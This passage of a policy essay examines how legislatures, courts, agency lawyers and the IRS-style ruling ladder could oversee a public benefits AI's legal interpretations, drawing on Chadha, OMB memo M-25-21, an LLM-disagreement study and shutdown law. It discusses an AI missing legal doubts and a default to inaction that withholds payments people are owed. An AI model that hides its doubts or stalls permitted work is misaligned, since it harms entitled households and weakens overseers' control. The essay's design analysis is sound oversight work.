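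Emergencies explain only some of the major rules that agencies issue without prior notice. GAO examined 123 such rules. For 92 of them, the agency claimed "good cause", a general exception for cases in which prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Agencies cited an emergency for 19 rules, less often than they cited a tight deadline set by Congress (36) or content that Congress had dictated (31). About 70% of the 123 rules involved payments to the public, and skipping the comment period got the money out sooner. Faster payment is a reasonable justification for those rules, but it would not help an agency that wanted to suspend benefits.

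Agencies invited comments afterwards on 77 of the 123 rules. By the end of June 2012 they had not published a follow-up rule or any response for 26 of these, although the public had commented on at least 15 of the 26. One of the 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health care law and attracted 4,627 comments. Some of these rules were less than two years old when GAO checked, so agencies may have responded to comments on a few of them later.

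When agencies did follow up, they changed the text of 31 of 51 rules, most often in response to comments. First versions written without outside advice evidently needed a lot of correction. For example, the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo in September 2009 and removed two of its requirements in August 2011, after reading the comments.

GAO recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond. The budget office replied that the timing and extent of a response should depend on the rule and the agency's resources. GAO still lists the recommendation as open. If each interim rule had expired after a year without a follow-up, agencies would have needed no encouragement to respond, though they might have rushed a few poor responses to meet the deadline.

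### What the US Constitution allows

Congress could probably put an expiry date on the interim rulings of federal agencies. Under the Supreme Court's decision in INS v. Chadha (1983), however, keeping a ruling in force after that date would require an act of Congress, passed by both houses and presented to the president.

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his US student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge, using powers that Congress had given the attorney general, let him stay because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The statute allowed either House of Congress to cancel such a decision by its own vote. In December 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled six such decisions, including Chadha's, without a debate, a recorded vote or printed copies of the resolution for members.

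The US Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House's vote counted as legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Legislation has to pass both Houses and then go to the president, who can sign or veto it. The decision had a wide effect because Congress had written 295 procedures of this type into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975.

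Several ways of reviewing an agency's decisions remain available. The table applies the Court's reasoning to interim rulings.

| Form of review | If Congress does nothing | Compatible with *Chadha*? |
|---|---|---|
| One House cancels the ruling | The ruling stays | No |
| Both Houses cancel it without involving the president | The ruling stays | No |
| The agency reports the ruling and waits before applying it, so that Congress can pass a law against it | The ruling takes effect | Yes |
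| Both Houses vote to cancel it and the president signs | The ruling stays | Yes |
| The ruling lapses on a fixed day unless a new law confirms it | The ruling lapses | Very likely, since the Court approved of time limits on an agency's authority |

A waiting period defeats the purpose of an interim ruling. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress cancel regulations with the president's signature. Congress cancelled only one regulation this way in the Act's first 20 years, mainly because presidents rarely agree to cancel the work of their own agencies, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both Houses.

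An expiry date removes that advantage. If Congress rejects or ignores the ruling, it lapses, and the president has nothing to veto. The REINS Act would have applied a similar idea to major regulations by requiring Congress to approve them, though an emergency rule could have run for a single 90-day period without approval. The House passed a version of the bill in 2023, but it did not become law.

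*Chadha* also affects the benefits agency's register, which names a legislative committee as the reviewer. A congressional committee could receive notice of the eight-week rule, hold a hearing and draft a bill, but it could not confirm or cancel the ruling. The UK Parliament does not face this obstacle. Ministers get their powers to make regulations from Acts of Parliament, which can make the regulations depend on a vote of one or both Houses.

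### How often Congress would answer

Congress once tried to approve executive decisions individually. From 1948 the attorney general could cancel a deportation only if both Houses approved the cancellation. A year later, the House Judiciary Committee reported that the arrangement was "not workable", because the attorney general submitted many thousands of cases every year. An interim ruling would cover thousands of cases, so Congress would vote far less often. But each vote would be on a disputed question of law, which usually takes longer to settle than whether one person may stay.

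Congress's record of overriding court decisions gives a rough idea of how many such questions it can handle. When Congress dislikes the Supreme Court's reading of a statute, it can override the decision by amending the statute. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) counts 276 overridden decisions, or about six a year, according to the abstract reproduced on Election Law Blog. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* puts the usual override rate at under 10% of the Court's statutory decisions, and perhaps much lower.

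Congress has overridden court rulings less often since 1999, after a "golden age" in the 1990s. The law professor Richard Hasen attributes the decline to the parties moving further apart. According to SCOTUSblog, Christiansen and Eskridge largely agree about the cause but expect overrides to recover, because interest groups, agencies and states will press Congress to update ageing statutes. A government designing a system today should assume the lower rate, since it can't count on the parties to cooperate when a ruling is about to lapse.

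Congress may leave a decision alone because it agrees with it, so these figures need careful reading. Christiansen and Eskridge class more overrides as updating or clarifying the law than as correcting what Congress saw as the Court's misreading of it, as Deborah Widiss notes in a response summarized by Election Law Blog. Congress also had no deadline in any of these cases. The UK Parliament voted on Covid regulations that it would probably have left alone under the made negative procedure, so an expiry date would presumably lead Congress to respond more often too.

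Even so, a public AI might need far more than six a year. If 40 agencies each issued one interim ruling a month, Congress would have 480 a year to consider. Most would lapse unread, including good ones, unless Congress voted on them in large batches.

Judicature's *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts often keep relying on precedents after Congress has overridden them. An AI trained on old judgments could make the same mistake, so the agency should enter each new statute in the register and test the AI on sample files before the AI resumes work.

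### A strong mandate with little time and little technical knowledge

The legislature has the best claim of any reviewer to settle what "reasonable evidence" should mean. Voters choose its members and can remove them, its debates and votes are normally public, and it wrote the phrase. It can also consider what the agency can afford and how much hardship is acceptable, which a judge looking for the best reading of the existing words is not supposed to decide. But today's members may not be the people who passed the statute. Their vote can change the rule for future cases, but a court would still have to decide whether last month's suspensions were lawful under the old words.

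This mandate means less if members do not understand the vote. In 1974, a year before Chadha's case, the House considered a similar resolution on six other named people. A member asked whether it confirmed what the attorney general intended to do, and the subcommittee chairman who had introduced it said it did. The US Supreme Court later pointed out that it did the opposite. That resolution was much simpler than a rule that depends on a six-week lag in a payroll database.

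Legislators hear about problems that agency counsel may miss. A family that loses its benefits by mistake may well call its representative's office, and 50 calls about recent job losses would be good evidence that the eight-week rule was failing. A small technical staff could compare those complaints with the agency's sample of results and give members a two-page summary of what the AI had done. This would cost little compared with the payments at stake, but the staff would need access to the agency's data from the day counsel signed, because a month leaves no time to negotiate access.

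Speed is harder to improve. In the United States, both Houses and the president would have to approve a statute before the period ends, and a longer period gives the AI more time to do damage. The benefits agency could allow 90 days for the vote while keeping its limit of 1,000 suspensions, so that a slow Congress would delay the agency without exposing more households. Congress could also guarantee each confirming bill a vote by a set date. Neither change would help with hundreds of rulings a year. If Congress confirmed them in bulk, members would know as little about most of them as the House knew about Chadha.

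## Sending harder and riskier questions to higher authorities

If Congress settles about six disputed readings a year and courts need months for each, a government has to reserve both for the hardest and riskiest questions. Tiered escalation leaves ordinary questions to agency counsel or an existing ruling. With thousands of decisions a day, the AI will have to sort most of the questions before any lawyer sees them.

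### A routing rule

The AI at the benefits agency could sort its questions in five steps:

1. Look in the register for a ruling that covers the question. If the case falls within its scope, apply it and record its number.
2. If there is no such ruling, work out the result under each plausible reading. If they all lead to the same result, act on it.
3. If the results differ, find every other file that raises the same question, including those likely to arrive in the next 30 days, and treat them as one question.
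4. Rate that question on severity, reversibility, the number of people affected, novelty, and disagreement between readings.
5. Send it to the highest tier that any one of those ratings calls for.

The thresholds below are invented, and a legislature would have to choose its own.

| Input | Agency counsel | Central government lawyers | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Delay or extra paperwork | Loss of income | Loss of liberty, or danger to life |
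| Reversibility | The agency can undo it in days | Money makes up for most of the harm | Nothing makes up for it |
| People who would lose something | Up to 1,000 | 1,001 to 50,000 | More than 50,000 |
| Novelty | Earlier rulings on similar facts | Earlier rulings on different facts, or none | No earlier ruling, and a constitutional right at stake |
| Disagreement | One reading is clearly stronger | The readings are about equally strong, or two agencies disagree | Courts have ruled differently |

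A letter asking a claimant to explain a payroll mismatch doesn't go past step 2, because the agency may send it under any reading of "reasonable evidence". If the rules give claimants "14 days" to reply and don't say whether weekends count, agency counsel can decide. Suspending payments to 1,000 households over a single mismatch each would reduce their income, so central government lawyers (in the United States, probably OLC) would rule on it. Suspending payments to all 51,000 households would need a court ruling.

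Step 5 uses the highest rating instead of adding up points because a low score on one input could offset a high score on another in a total. For example, an action that could kill one person would score low on the number of people affected, so the question might go to a junior lawyer if points were added up.

Each tier also needs a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes.

| Tier | Deadline | If nobody answers in time |
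|---|---|---|
| Standing rule in the register | None, since the AI applies it at once | Once the rule expires, the question goes to agency counsel |
| Agency counsel | Two working days | The AI uses the reading that takes least from the people affected |
| Central government lawyers | Ten working days | The same, and the head of the office explains the delay in the register |
| Court | A date the judge sets | Payments continue until judgment |

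An AI that defends a network would need much shorter deadlines, and if a question went unanswered, it would fall back on a response that lawyers had approved in advance. Passing unanswered questions up to the next tier would leave the central lawyers with the whole backlog, because counsel will miss most deadlines when they have too much work.

### The tax authority's ladder

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a system like this for decades, in which people do the sorting. An examiner who checks a tax return normally applies published rules. If those rules don't settle a legal question, the field office can ask the IRS's chief counsel for a technical advice memorandum. Taxpayers can also request a letter ruling, usually before a transaction, on how the law would apply to it. When a question matters to many taxpayers, the IRS can publish a revenue ruling. Regulations, which the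 IRS issues with the Treasury Department, rank above revenue rulings.

| Document | Who asks | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advice memorandum | An IRS field office | The IRS, in that taxpayer's case |
| Letter ruling | The taxpayer | The IRS, towards that taxpayer, if the facts in the request were accurate |
| Revenue ruling | Nobody has to | IRS staff, in every case with the same facts |
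| Regulation | Nobody has to | The IRS and taxpayers, unless a court finds it invalid |

The University of San Diego law library guide *IRS Pronouncements* notes that revenue rulings "are not the law", although the IRS must follow them. A taxpayer who disagrees with one can still go to court.

The IRS reissues its procedures every year and published the 2026 set on 29 December 2025. *IRS roundup* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, explains that the set covers when and how chief counsel's offices give technical advice, and what rights taxpayers have when a field office asks for it.

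The benefits agency could separate answers in individual cases from general rules, as the IRS does. By statute, nobody may cite an IRS letter ruling or technical advice memorandum as precedent, so a hasty answer affects one taxpayer. If every answer from agency counsel immediately became a standing rule in the register, a hasty one would affect every similar household that night. Counsel's answer could instead apply only to the files in front of them, and become a standing rule after a more senior lawyer had seen how it worked in, say, 50 cases.

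The IRS also lets the person affected ask for a ruling. A household that received notice of a suspension could ask for its question to be sent up a tier, which would help when the AI had rated the question too low. Few households could afford the fees and advisers that a letter ruling often involves, so the request would have to be free and simple.

Each year, the IRS publishes a list of areas in which it will not give rulings (KPMG, *IRS annual revenue procedures for 2026*, 2025). A public AI needs a similar list. If counsel never rule on disputed questions of fact, for example, the AI should send those questions straight to a caseworker instead of waiting two days for a refusal.

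### High-impact AI in the US government

The US government already sorts its AI systems by what is at stake. The rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which Vought, the White House budget director, issued in April 2025. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use meet this test. One category includes deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits and detecting benefit fraud, so it would almost certainly cover the benefits agency's AI.

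Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, and monitor results afterwards. They must train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. They must also offer the people affected human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to send feedback. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements.

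Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

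M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the government's personnel office told agencies that M-25-21 overrides the office's own advice if the two conflict (Kupor, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, 2026).

The scheme differs from the routing rule in two ways. It rates a whole use of AI, usually before deployment, while a legal question may not arise until the AI is processing files. A high rating also brings more testing and paperwork, but it does not send a disputed phrase to a higher legal authority. It directs agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk. At the benefits agency, testing under M-25-21 would probably have revealed the six-week payroll lag, but M-25-21 does not specify who decides what "reasonable evidence" means.

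### When the agency rates its own stakes

When the body that wants to use an AI also decides how serious the use is, it can overrule a presumption that the use is serious. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classed 12% of them as high-impact, down from about 16% in the nearest equivalent categories the year before. In another 110 cases, roughly one for every four uses they did class as high-impact, agencies decided that a use on the list of those presumed high-impact was not.

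The health department marked only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, although FedScoop cautioned that the published information does not show whether the department misclassified any. Some agencies changed their ratings around the deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency dropped the high-impact label from a records management system and the Department of Energy dropped it from two Microsoft Copilot tools. Hardly any agency used a waiver.

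Some of these changes may well be right, since an office assistant that drafts e-mails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the rules make it easier to reclassify a system than to ask for a waiver. Any appropriate official can write down why a presumed use falls outside the definition and notify the chief AI officer, while a waiver requires that officer's decision, a risk assessment and yearly recertification.

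Critics mostly object to the words "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said it can be hard to tell whether an AI's output is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process.

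The personnel office's guidance on hiring shows how much depends on those words. Kupor, its director, advises that AI résumé screening is typically not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and justifies the decision from them. If officials in practice just sign off on the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The test is sensible, but it depends on how staff behave when they are busy. An agency usually has to predict this before the system is running, and it makes the prediction itself.

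The independent reviewer could correct some of these judgements but becomes involved only after a use has been classed as high-impact, because other uses don't need an impact assessment. The chief AI officer can overrule a low rating at any time but is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

The legislature could set severity and reversibility ratings in advance for each type of action a public AI might take. Suspending a payment, for example, would always count as a loss of income, and the agency could not dispute that rating in individual cases. Central lawyers could also receive a daily list of the questions that agency counsel had kept, and could take over any of them.

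### Can an AI tell that a question is hard?

The routing rule fails if the AI doesn't notice that a phrase has more than one plausible reading. He and colleagues, whose 2025 study included the elevator test, developed a way to measure this kind of doubt. They ask a panel of interpreters whether an AI's response complies with a rule, and calculate how mixed the answers are. If P(y) is the share of the panel that gives answer y, the disagreement D in scenario s is the Shannon entropy of the answers:

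D(s) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

With yes-or-no answers and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. One dissenter in a panel of five gives 0.72, and two give 0.97.

In one experiment, the panel was five openly available language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models into rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", and applied them to real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios tested. For a rule about universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in more than 85% of scenarios.

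They then tried to reduce the disagreement by telling all five models how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal methods, including a narrow one modelled on textualism and a broad one modelled on purposivism, and tested them on 5,000 conversations with the five most disputed rules. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

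Limiting the permitted methods can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in principle it can only reduce it. If ten of 12 methods lead to "yes" and two to "no", disagreement (D) is 0.65, but if a legislature allowed only four of them, two from each side, D would rise to 1. An agency should test a prescribed method on sample files before relying on it.

The other experiment changed the rules instead of the readers. Here a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, played 12 interpreters by following each of the 12 instructions in turn. The researchers chose the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. A smaller model saw three difficult conversations and proposed ten new wordings of a rule. The wording with the least disagreement became the starting point for the next round, for up to ten rounds or until the improvement fell below 0.01. In a second version, they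 trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement and a penalty for straying from the original text. Four of the best results, measured on 5,000 new conversations, were:

| Original rule: the response must… | Revised rule: the response must… | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 → 0.033 |
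| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights, and rights of association | not infringe upon any of these | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 → 0.016 |
| respect the right to freedom of thought, conscience, opinion, expression, assembly, and religion | not contain any content that violates that right | 0.317 → 0.051 |

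Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions that the researchers selected. But a duty not to infringe privacy requires less than a duty to respect it, which may partly explain why interpreters agree more easily. The fifth rule has the same problem, because one version requires the AI to "discourage and oppose" torture and the other only forbids it to promote or condone torture. (The paper is inconsistent about which came first.) He and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

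An agency can't reword a statute to make it easier to apply, but it could use this method on its own rulings. Before counsel sign the eight-week rule, 12 simulated interpreters could apply the draft to several hundred files. If they disagreed about whether a mismatch that disappeared for a few days in the middle "has lasted" eight weeks, counsel could fix the wording that afternoon.

D is a useful but incomplete test of whether a question is hard. A high value is a good reason to ask a lawyer, but a low value is weaker evidence that the law is clear, because the models may share tendencies. In the study, all five leaned towards broad readings when they had no instructions, though less so for some rules. A panel of such models might agree that one payroll mismatch is enough, and the question would never reach a lawyer, even if most judges would prefer the narrow reading. The models were also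 small by 2026 standards, and the rules were principles for a chatbot, not statutes. Newer models may agree with each other more often, but that alone wouldn't show that they agree with courts.

An AI may also notice doubt without stopping to ask about it. Before deployment, the benefits agency could give its AI 1,000 test files, 200 of which lawyers had marked as raising an open question. It would count how many of the 200 the AI failed to flag and how many of the other 800 it flagged needlessly. It should then run the same files again with the names changed and the paragraphs reordered. If the AI flags a file in one run but not the other, the agency can't rely on its routing, even if its average accuracy is high.

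### The lawyers' time

Suppose the agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and the AI flags 0.5% of them for counsel. At two hours each, these 50 questions would take 100 lawyer-hours a day, or 13 lawyers working eight-hour days on nothing else. A large agency could afford to employ that many lawyers for this work.

At 5%, counsel receive 500 questions a day, which take 125 lawyers a total of 1,000 hours to answer. If the agency still has 13 lawyers, they can answer 52 questions a day and leave 448. After 20 working days, almost 9,000 questions would be unanswered, and a new one would wait about eight months. With the two-day deadline, the fallback reading would decide about nine in ten flagged questions, although nobody had chosen it for those cases. Counsel could try to keep up by spending only 12 minutes on each question, but they would then probably sign whatever reading the AI listed first.

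Even a fairly accurate AI could flag hundreds of files needlessly. Suppose 50 of 10,000 files raise a real question. If the AI catches 45 of them and wrongly flags one in 20 of the other 9,950, it sends counsel more than 540 files, and only about one in 12 raises a real question. A lower false-alarm rate would therefore save more of counsel's time than faster lawyers would. Flagging every file on which one of five models dissents would be unworkable if the models disagreed about the statute as often as they did about the most disputed chatbot principles.

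Step 3 of the routing rule helps most, because many flags will concern the same question. If the 500 flags come down to 30 different questions, counsel need 60 hours to answer them. Spending five minutes per file to check that the answer fits takes another 42 hours, which brings the total back to about 100. The number of new questions should fall as the register fills up, until a new statute or data source produces another wave. The agency should plan its staffing for the week when a wave arrives, not for an average week, and counsel should answer the questions with the highest stakes first.

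### Questions that never reach the right tier

Random checks of unflagged files can catch only a few of the questions that the AI misses. If 1% of these files hide a real question, the AI misses about 100 a day. Lawyers who read 60 files a day, at half an hour each, would find about 12 of the roughly 2,000 questions missed in a month of 20 working days. Those 12 are enough to estimate how often the AI misses something. They can also help the agency find many of the others, because it can search for a phrase that the AI overlooked in one file and has probably overlooked elsewhere.

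Officials can also keep a question in a low tier by dividing it up. If more than 50,000 suspensions require a court, a manager could order 51 batches of 1,000. The routing rule therefore has to count people by legal question over a fixed period, such as a year, rather than by batch. An agency can still use a small first batch to test whether a reading works, but the 50,001st household should trigger the court tier. M-25-21 has a similar gap. It exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" without setting a number for either, so an agency could run one pilot after another.

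Dividing a process into stages is harder to detect. The personnel office's guidance has separate assessments of whether an AI may draft the job requirements, summarize the applications, recommend whom to reject, and score the candidates. Each use is typically rated as not high-impact if an official reviews the work independently. An applicant could face AI at all four stages, with a slightly careless review at each, and nobody would have rated the combined effect. At the benefits agency, one system might score the mismatches, another choose which households to examine, and a third draft the suspension letters. The agency should rate these systems together, by their final effect on the household.

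## Doing nothing until the law is clear

While a question is pending before a higher authority, the AI still has to decide what to do about the cases in front of it. The simplest rule is a default to inaction, under which the AI waits for an interpreter's permission. The US government applies a similar rule to its own spending, which led agencies to send home about 650,000 employees in autumn 2025. How cautious such a rule is depends on what the AI was doing when the doubt arose.

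### What counts as doing nothing

Suppose the benefits agency's AI also pays 400,000 households on the first of each month, in addition to looking for overpayments. A new statute takes effect on 25 May. It limits payments to people who are "habitually resident" in the country but doesn't define the phrase. About 30,000 recipients spent part of last year abroad. Ordering the AI to do nothing until the phrase is clear could have four different results.

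| Instruction | What the AI does on 1 June | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't start | Pays current recipients but holds new applications from people who were abroad | New applicants, who go without money |
| Stop midway | Halts the payment run when it notices the problem, after paying 18,000 of the 30,000 | The other 12,000, because of their place in the queue |
| Continue the last lawful state | Pays all 30,000, as it did in May | The public purse, if the statute now excludes some of them |
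| Hand over to a human | Sends 30,000 files to caseworkers | Everyone in the queue, since 20 caseworkers who spend ten minutes on each file need over six weeks |

When an AI already makes payments, they continue unless something stops them, so halting the AI is an action with consequences. A family that has received the same sum every month for two years may have signed a lease that depends on it. American constitutional law also treats stopping benefits as an action. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. An agency would be unlikely to avoid that duty by describing the stop as a pause.

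A default to inaction therefore doesn't settle what the agency should do on 1 June, because paying and stopping are both legally doubtful. Continuing to pay as it did in May is probably the best choice, since the agency can try to recover any overpayment later. But May's payments were lawful under the old statute, and whether such payments are still lawful is in dispute.

Carrying on as before would also be wrong for some other tasks. If an AI is running an emergency wiretap and nobody knows whether the authorization still covers the target, the AI should stop, because continuing to listen intrudes on the target's privacy. An AI that is halfway through moving patient records between two hospitals should finish or undo the transfer, because stopping would leave doctors at both with incomplete files. The agency has to decide, for each type of action, what the AI should do while it waits. If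 the AI is to hand the task to a person, someone must be on duty with enough time and information to take over.

### Why waiting is attractive

A default to inaction is easier to write and audit than a routing rule with five ratings. An inspector only has to check the AI's log against the register for doubtful actions that no ruling covered. The AI still has to notice when the law is unclear, which is also the hard part of escalation, but it doesn't have to judge how serious the question is.

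The rule is most useful where a mistake cannot be undone. If US interrogators in 2002 had needed to wait until a court or Congress defined "severe" pain, the CIA could not have begun waterboarding on the basis of a secret memo. The rule also gives agencies a reason to press legislators for clearer law, which they have little reason to do when they can act on their own reading of a vague phrase. Legislators have a mandate to make that choice, and voters can hold them responsible for it.

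The effect of a default to inaction depends on who can declare the law clear. The interrogators did have permission from an interpreter, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). If agency counsel can declare the law clear, the AI just waits for counsel's interim ruling. If only a court or legislature can, the AI may wait for more than a year.

### Delay, obstruction and duties to act

The plainest objection to waiting is that it harms people who may turn out to have been in the right, such as the 12,000 unpaid households. This harm is also easy to overlook, because a payment on hold may produce no document, whereas a wrongful suspension produces a signed decision that the family can appeal.

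Waiting also lets anyone who can raise a doubt delay a program. A group that opposes a housing benefit could send the agency a letter proposing a rival reading of one clause. The letter would take an afternoon to write, or a few minutes with a language model, and the agency might need a year to get an answer from a court. The group could then send another letter about the next clause. A lawsuit doesn't usually stop the government unless a judge orders a temporary halt. A public AI should likewise continue despite an objection unless a lawyer finds within, say, two days that the rival reading is plausible and would change the result in real cases.

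Inaction can also break the law. The benefits statute may require payment within 30 days of approval, and another section requires the agency to stop improper payments at once. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 706(1)), a federal court must "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to cases where the plaintiff can point to a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. A household with an approved claim could meet that test, but a charity that accused the agency of failing to promote the welfare of children could not. Where the agency has discretion, a court can order it to make a decision but can't dictate the outcome.

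When a statute sets no deadline, judges often assess an agency's delay using factors from *TRAC v. FCC*, a 1984 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. They ask whether the agency's pace follows a "rule of reason" and what Congress indicated about timing. Delay is harder to excuse when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation. Judges also consider whom the delay hurts and what other work a faster decision would displace. They can find a delay unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith. Under this test, legal doubt might justify a delay of a few weeks, but an instruction to wait indefinitely would be hard to defend.

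In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule against somebody. Probably nobody could force the AI to start suspending payments if it held back because it was unsure what "reasonable evidence" meant, but thousands of people could sue if it declined to make payments. When the AI flags a question to counsel, it should therefore list any law that might require the action, with its deadline, as well as the law that might forbid it.

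### How an old spending law came to require shutdowns

The Antideficiency Act, a group of US statutes that began in 1870, shows what happens when a government makes stopping the default. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that federal officials generally may not commit the government to pay money before Congress has appropriated it. Nor may they accept unpaid work, except in emergencies or when nobody could later claim pay for it. Officials who break these rules can lose their jobs, and those who do so wilfully can go to prison for up to two years. The Act has no matching penalty for stopping something that could lawfully have continued, so a nervous official has a good reason to stop.

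For more than a century, agencies did not think the Act required them to close. When an appropriation lapsed, the White House budget office told them to avoid hiring, new grants and non-emergency travel, but staff kept working. Congress usually approved the spending afterwards.

Two legal opinions ended this practice in 1980. In March the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, concluded in GAO's *Interpretation of a Section of U.S.C. in the Antideficiency Act* (1980) that any supervisor who lets staff work without an appropriation violates the Act. He did not believe, however, that Congress wanted agencies to close. In April Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti agreed with this conclusion, reasoning that Congress would not have needed to approve past spending if the law had already allowed it. According to GAO's *Funding Gaps Jeopardize Federal Government Operations* (1981),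 his ruling required agencies to end all operations when their money ran out.

A lawyer's reading of an old law turned an inconvenience into a shutdown, although Congress had not changed the law in between. So even this default to inaction began with an interpreter's choice.

Civiletti soon had to say which work could continue. His second opinion, the Justice Department's *Authority for the Continuance of Government Functions* (1981), interprets the Act's exception for emergencies involving "the safety of human life or the protection of property". To qualify, the work must have a "reasonable and articulable connection" with safety or property, and there must be some reasonable likelihood that delay would compromise one of them "in some degree".

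Civiletti's reading of the exception was generous. The 1884 exception covered only a "sudden emergency" involving loss of life or destruction of property, and its supporters had lifeboat stations in mind. Congress adopted looser wording in 1950 without explaining the change, and Civiletti inferred that it meant to allow more. He also relied on the budget office's practice of treating the work of meat inspection lawyers and air accident investigators as emergency work under a related provision. Congress later narrowed the exception, which now excludes "ongoing, regular functions of government" unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property.

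A footnote in the 1981 opinion deals with a problem close to the benefits agency's. Some benefits, such as old-age pensions, come from permanent funds, but the staff who administer them depend on annual appropriations. Civiletti thought the pensions need not stop if only the staff's money lapsed, because he inferred permission to keep administering the benefits from the fact that Congress had continued to fund them. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that an agency may not perform a function during a lapse merely because a statute requires it to.

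### Who decides what is an emergency

Agencies mostly decide this themselves. Civiletti recommended that each agency head, with the general counsel's help, list the agency's emergency functions for the budget office in a form the office could send to Congress. According to Federal News Network, agencies now keep such plans up to date and the budget office publishes them. Frank Reeder, a former budget official, told the outlet that agencies had interpreted Civiletti's opinion liberally until the Clinton administration enforced it strictly in the shutdowns of 1995 and 1996.

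Courts can sometimes settle whether a particular task may continue. When the Justice Department's funding lapses, it usually asks judges to pause civil cases. If a judge refuses, the department treats the refusal as legal authority to keep its lawyers working.

The president can intervene too. The appropriation for military pay had lapsed by the payday of 15 October 2025, so President Trump directed the Pentagon to pay the troops from other money that was still available. According to White House talking points reported in the press, the money came from research and testing accounts. Normally, when Congress provides a specific fund for an expense, an agency may not use a more general one. In the talking points, the White House argued that the specific fund no longer existed after it lapsed, so the general one became available. The Congressional Research Service says this reasoning appears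 to be novel, and is not aware of clear support for it from any attorney general or comptroller general.

Few people objected to soldiers getting paid, but the executive branch paid them without Congress, by finding a reading of the law that allowed it once waiting became painful enough. A government that told its public AI to wait should expect the same pressure on whoever can lift the order.

### Three lapses and their cost

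The autumn 2025 shutdown ran from 1 October to 12 November, or 42 full days. Two partial lapses followed within months.

| Lapse | Length | Who lost funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | 42 full days | All agencies that depend on annual appropriations |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Four days | Many departments, including Defense, State, Treasury and Health |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | 76 days | The Department of Homeland Security |

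CBS News' *What to know about the partial government shutdown* lists the departments affected in January, and NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* gives the length of both 2026 lapses. Another lapse is possible because funding runs out after 11 December 2026 and legislators had no agreement at the end of November (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*).

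The Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025), published two weeks before the autumn shutdown ended, estimated that a six-week shutdown would delay $54 billion of government spending. Most of the damage to the economy would reverse once funding resumed, but about $11 billion of output would be lost for good because furloughed employees could not make up the work they had missed. The BEA, which compiles the US national accounts, later estimated that the loss of federal employees' work alone took about 1.0 percentage point off fourth-quarter growth.

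Measures of national output leave out some of the harm from a government shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026) lists $5.3 billion in loans that 10,000 small businesses did not receive on time, according to the agency that handles the loans. Stopping can also have irreversible effects. The government did not carry out its October household survey, so there will never be an official unemployment rate for that month.

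On average, about 600,000 employees kept working without pay while 650,000 stayed at home. The exceptions therefore covered almost half of the civilian staff whose pay had lapsed, and a rule without them would have become intolerable within days.

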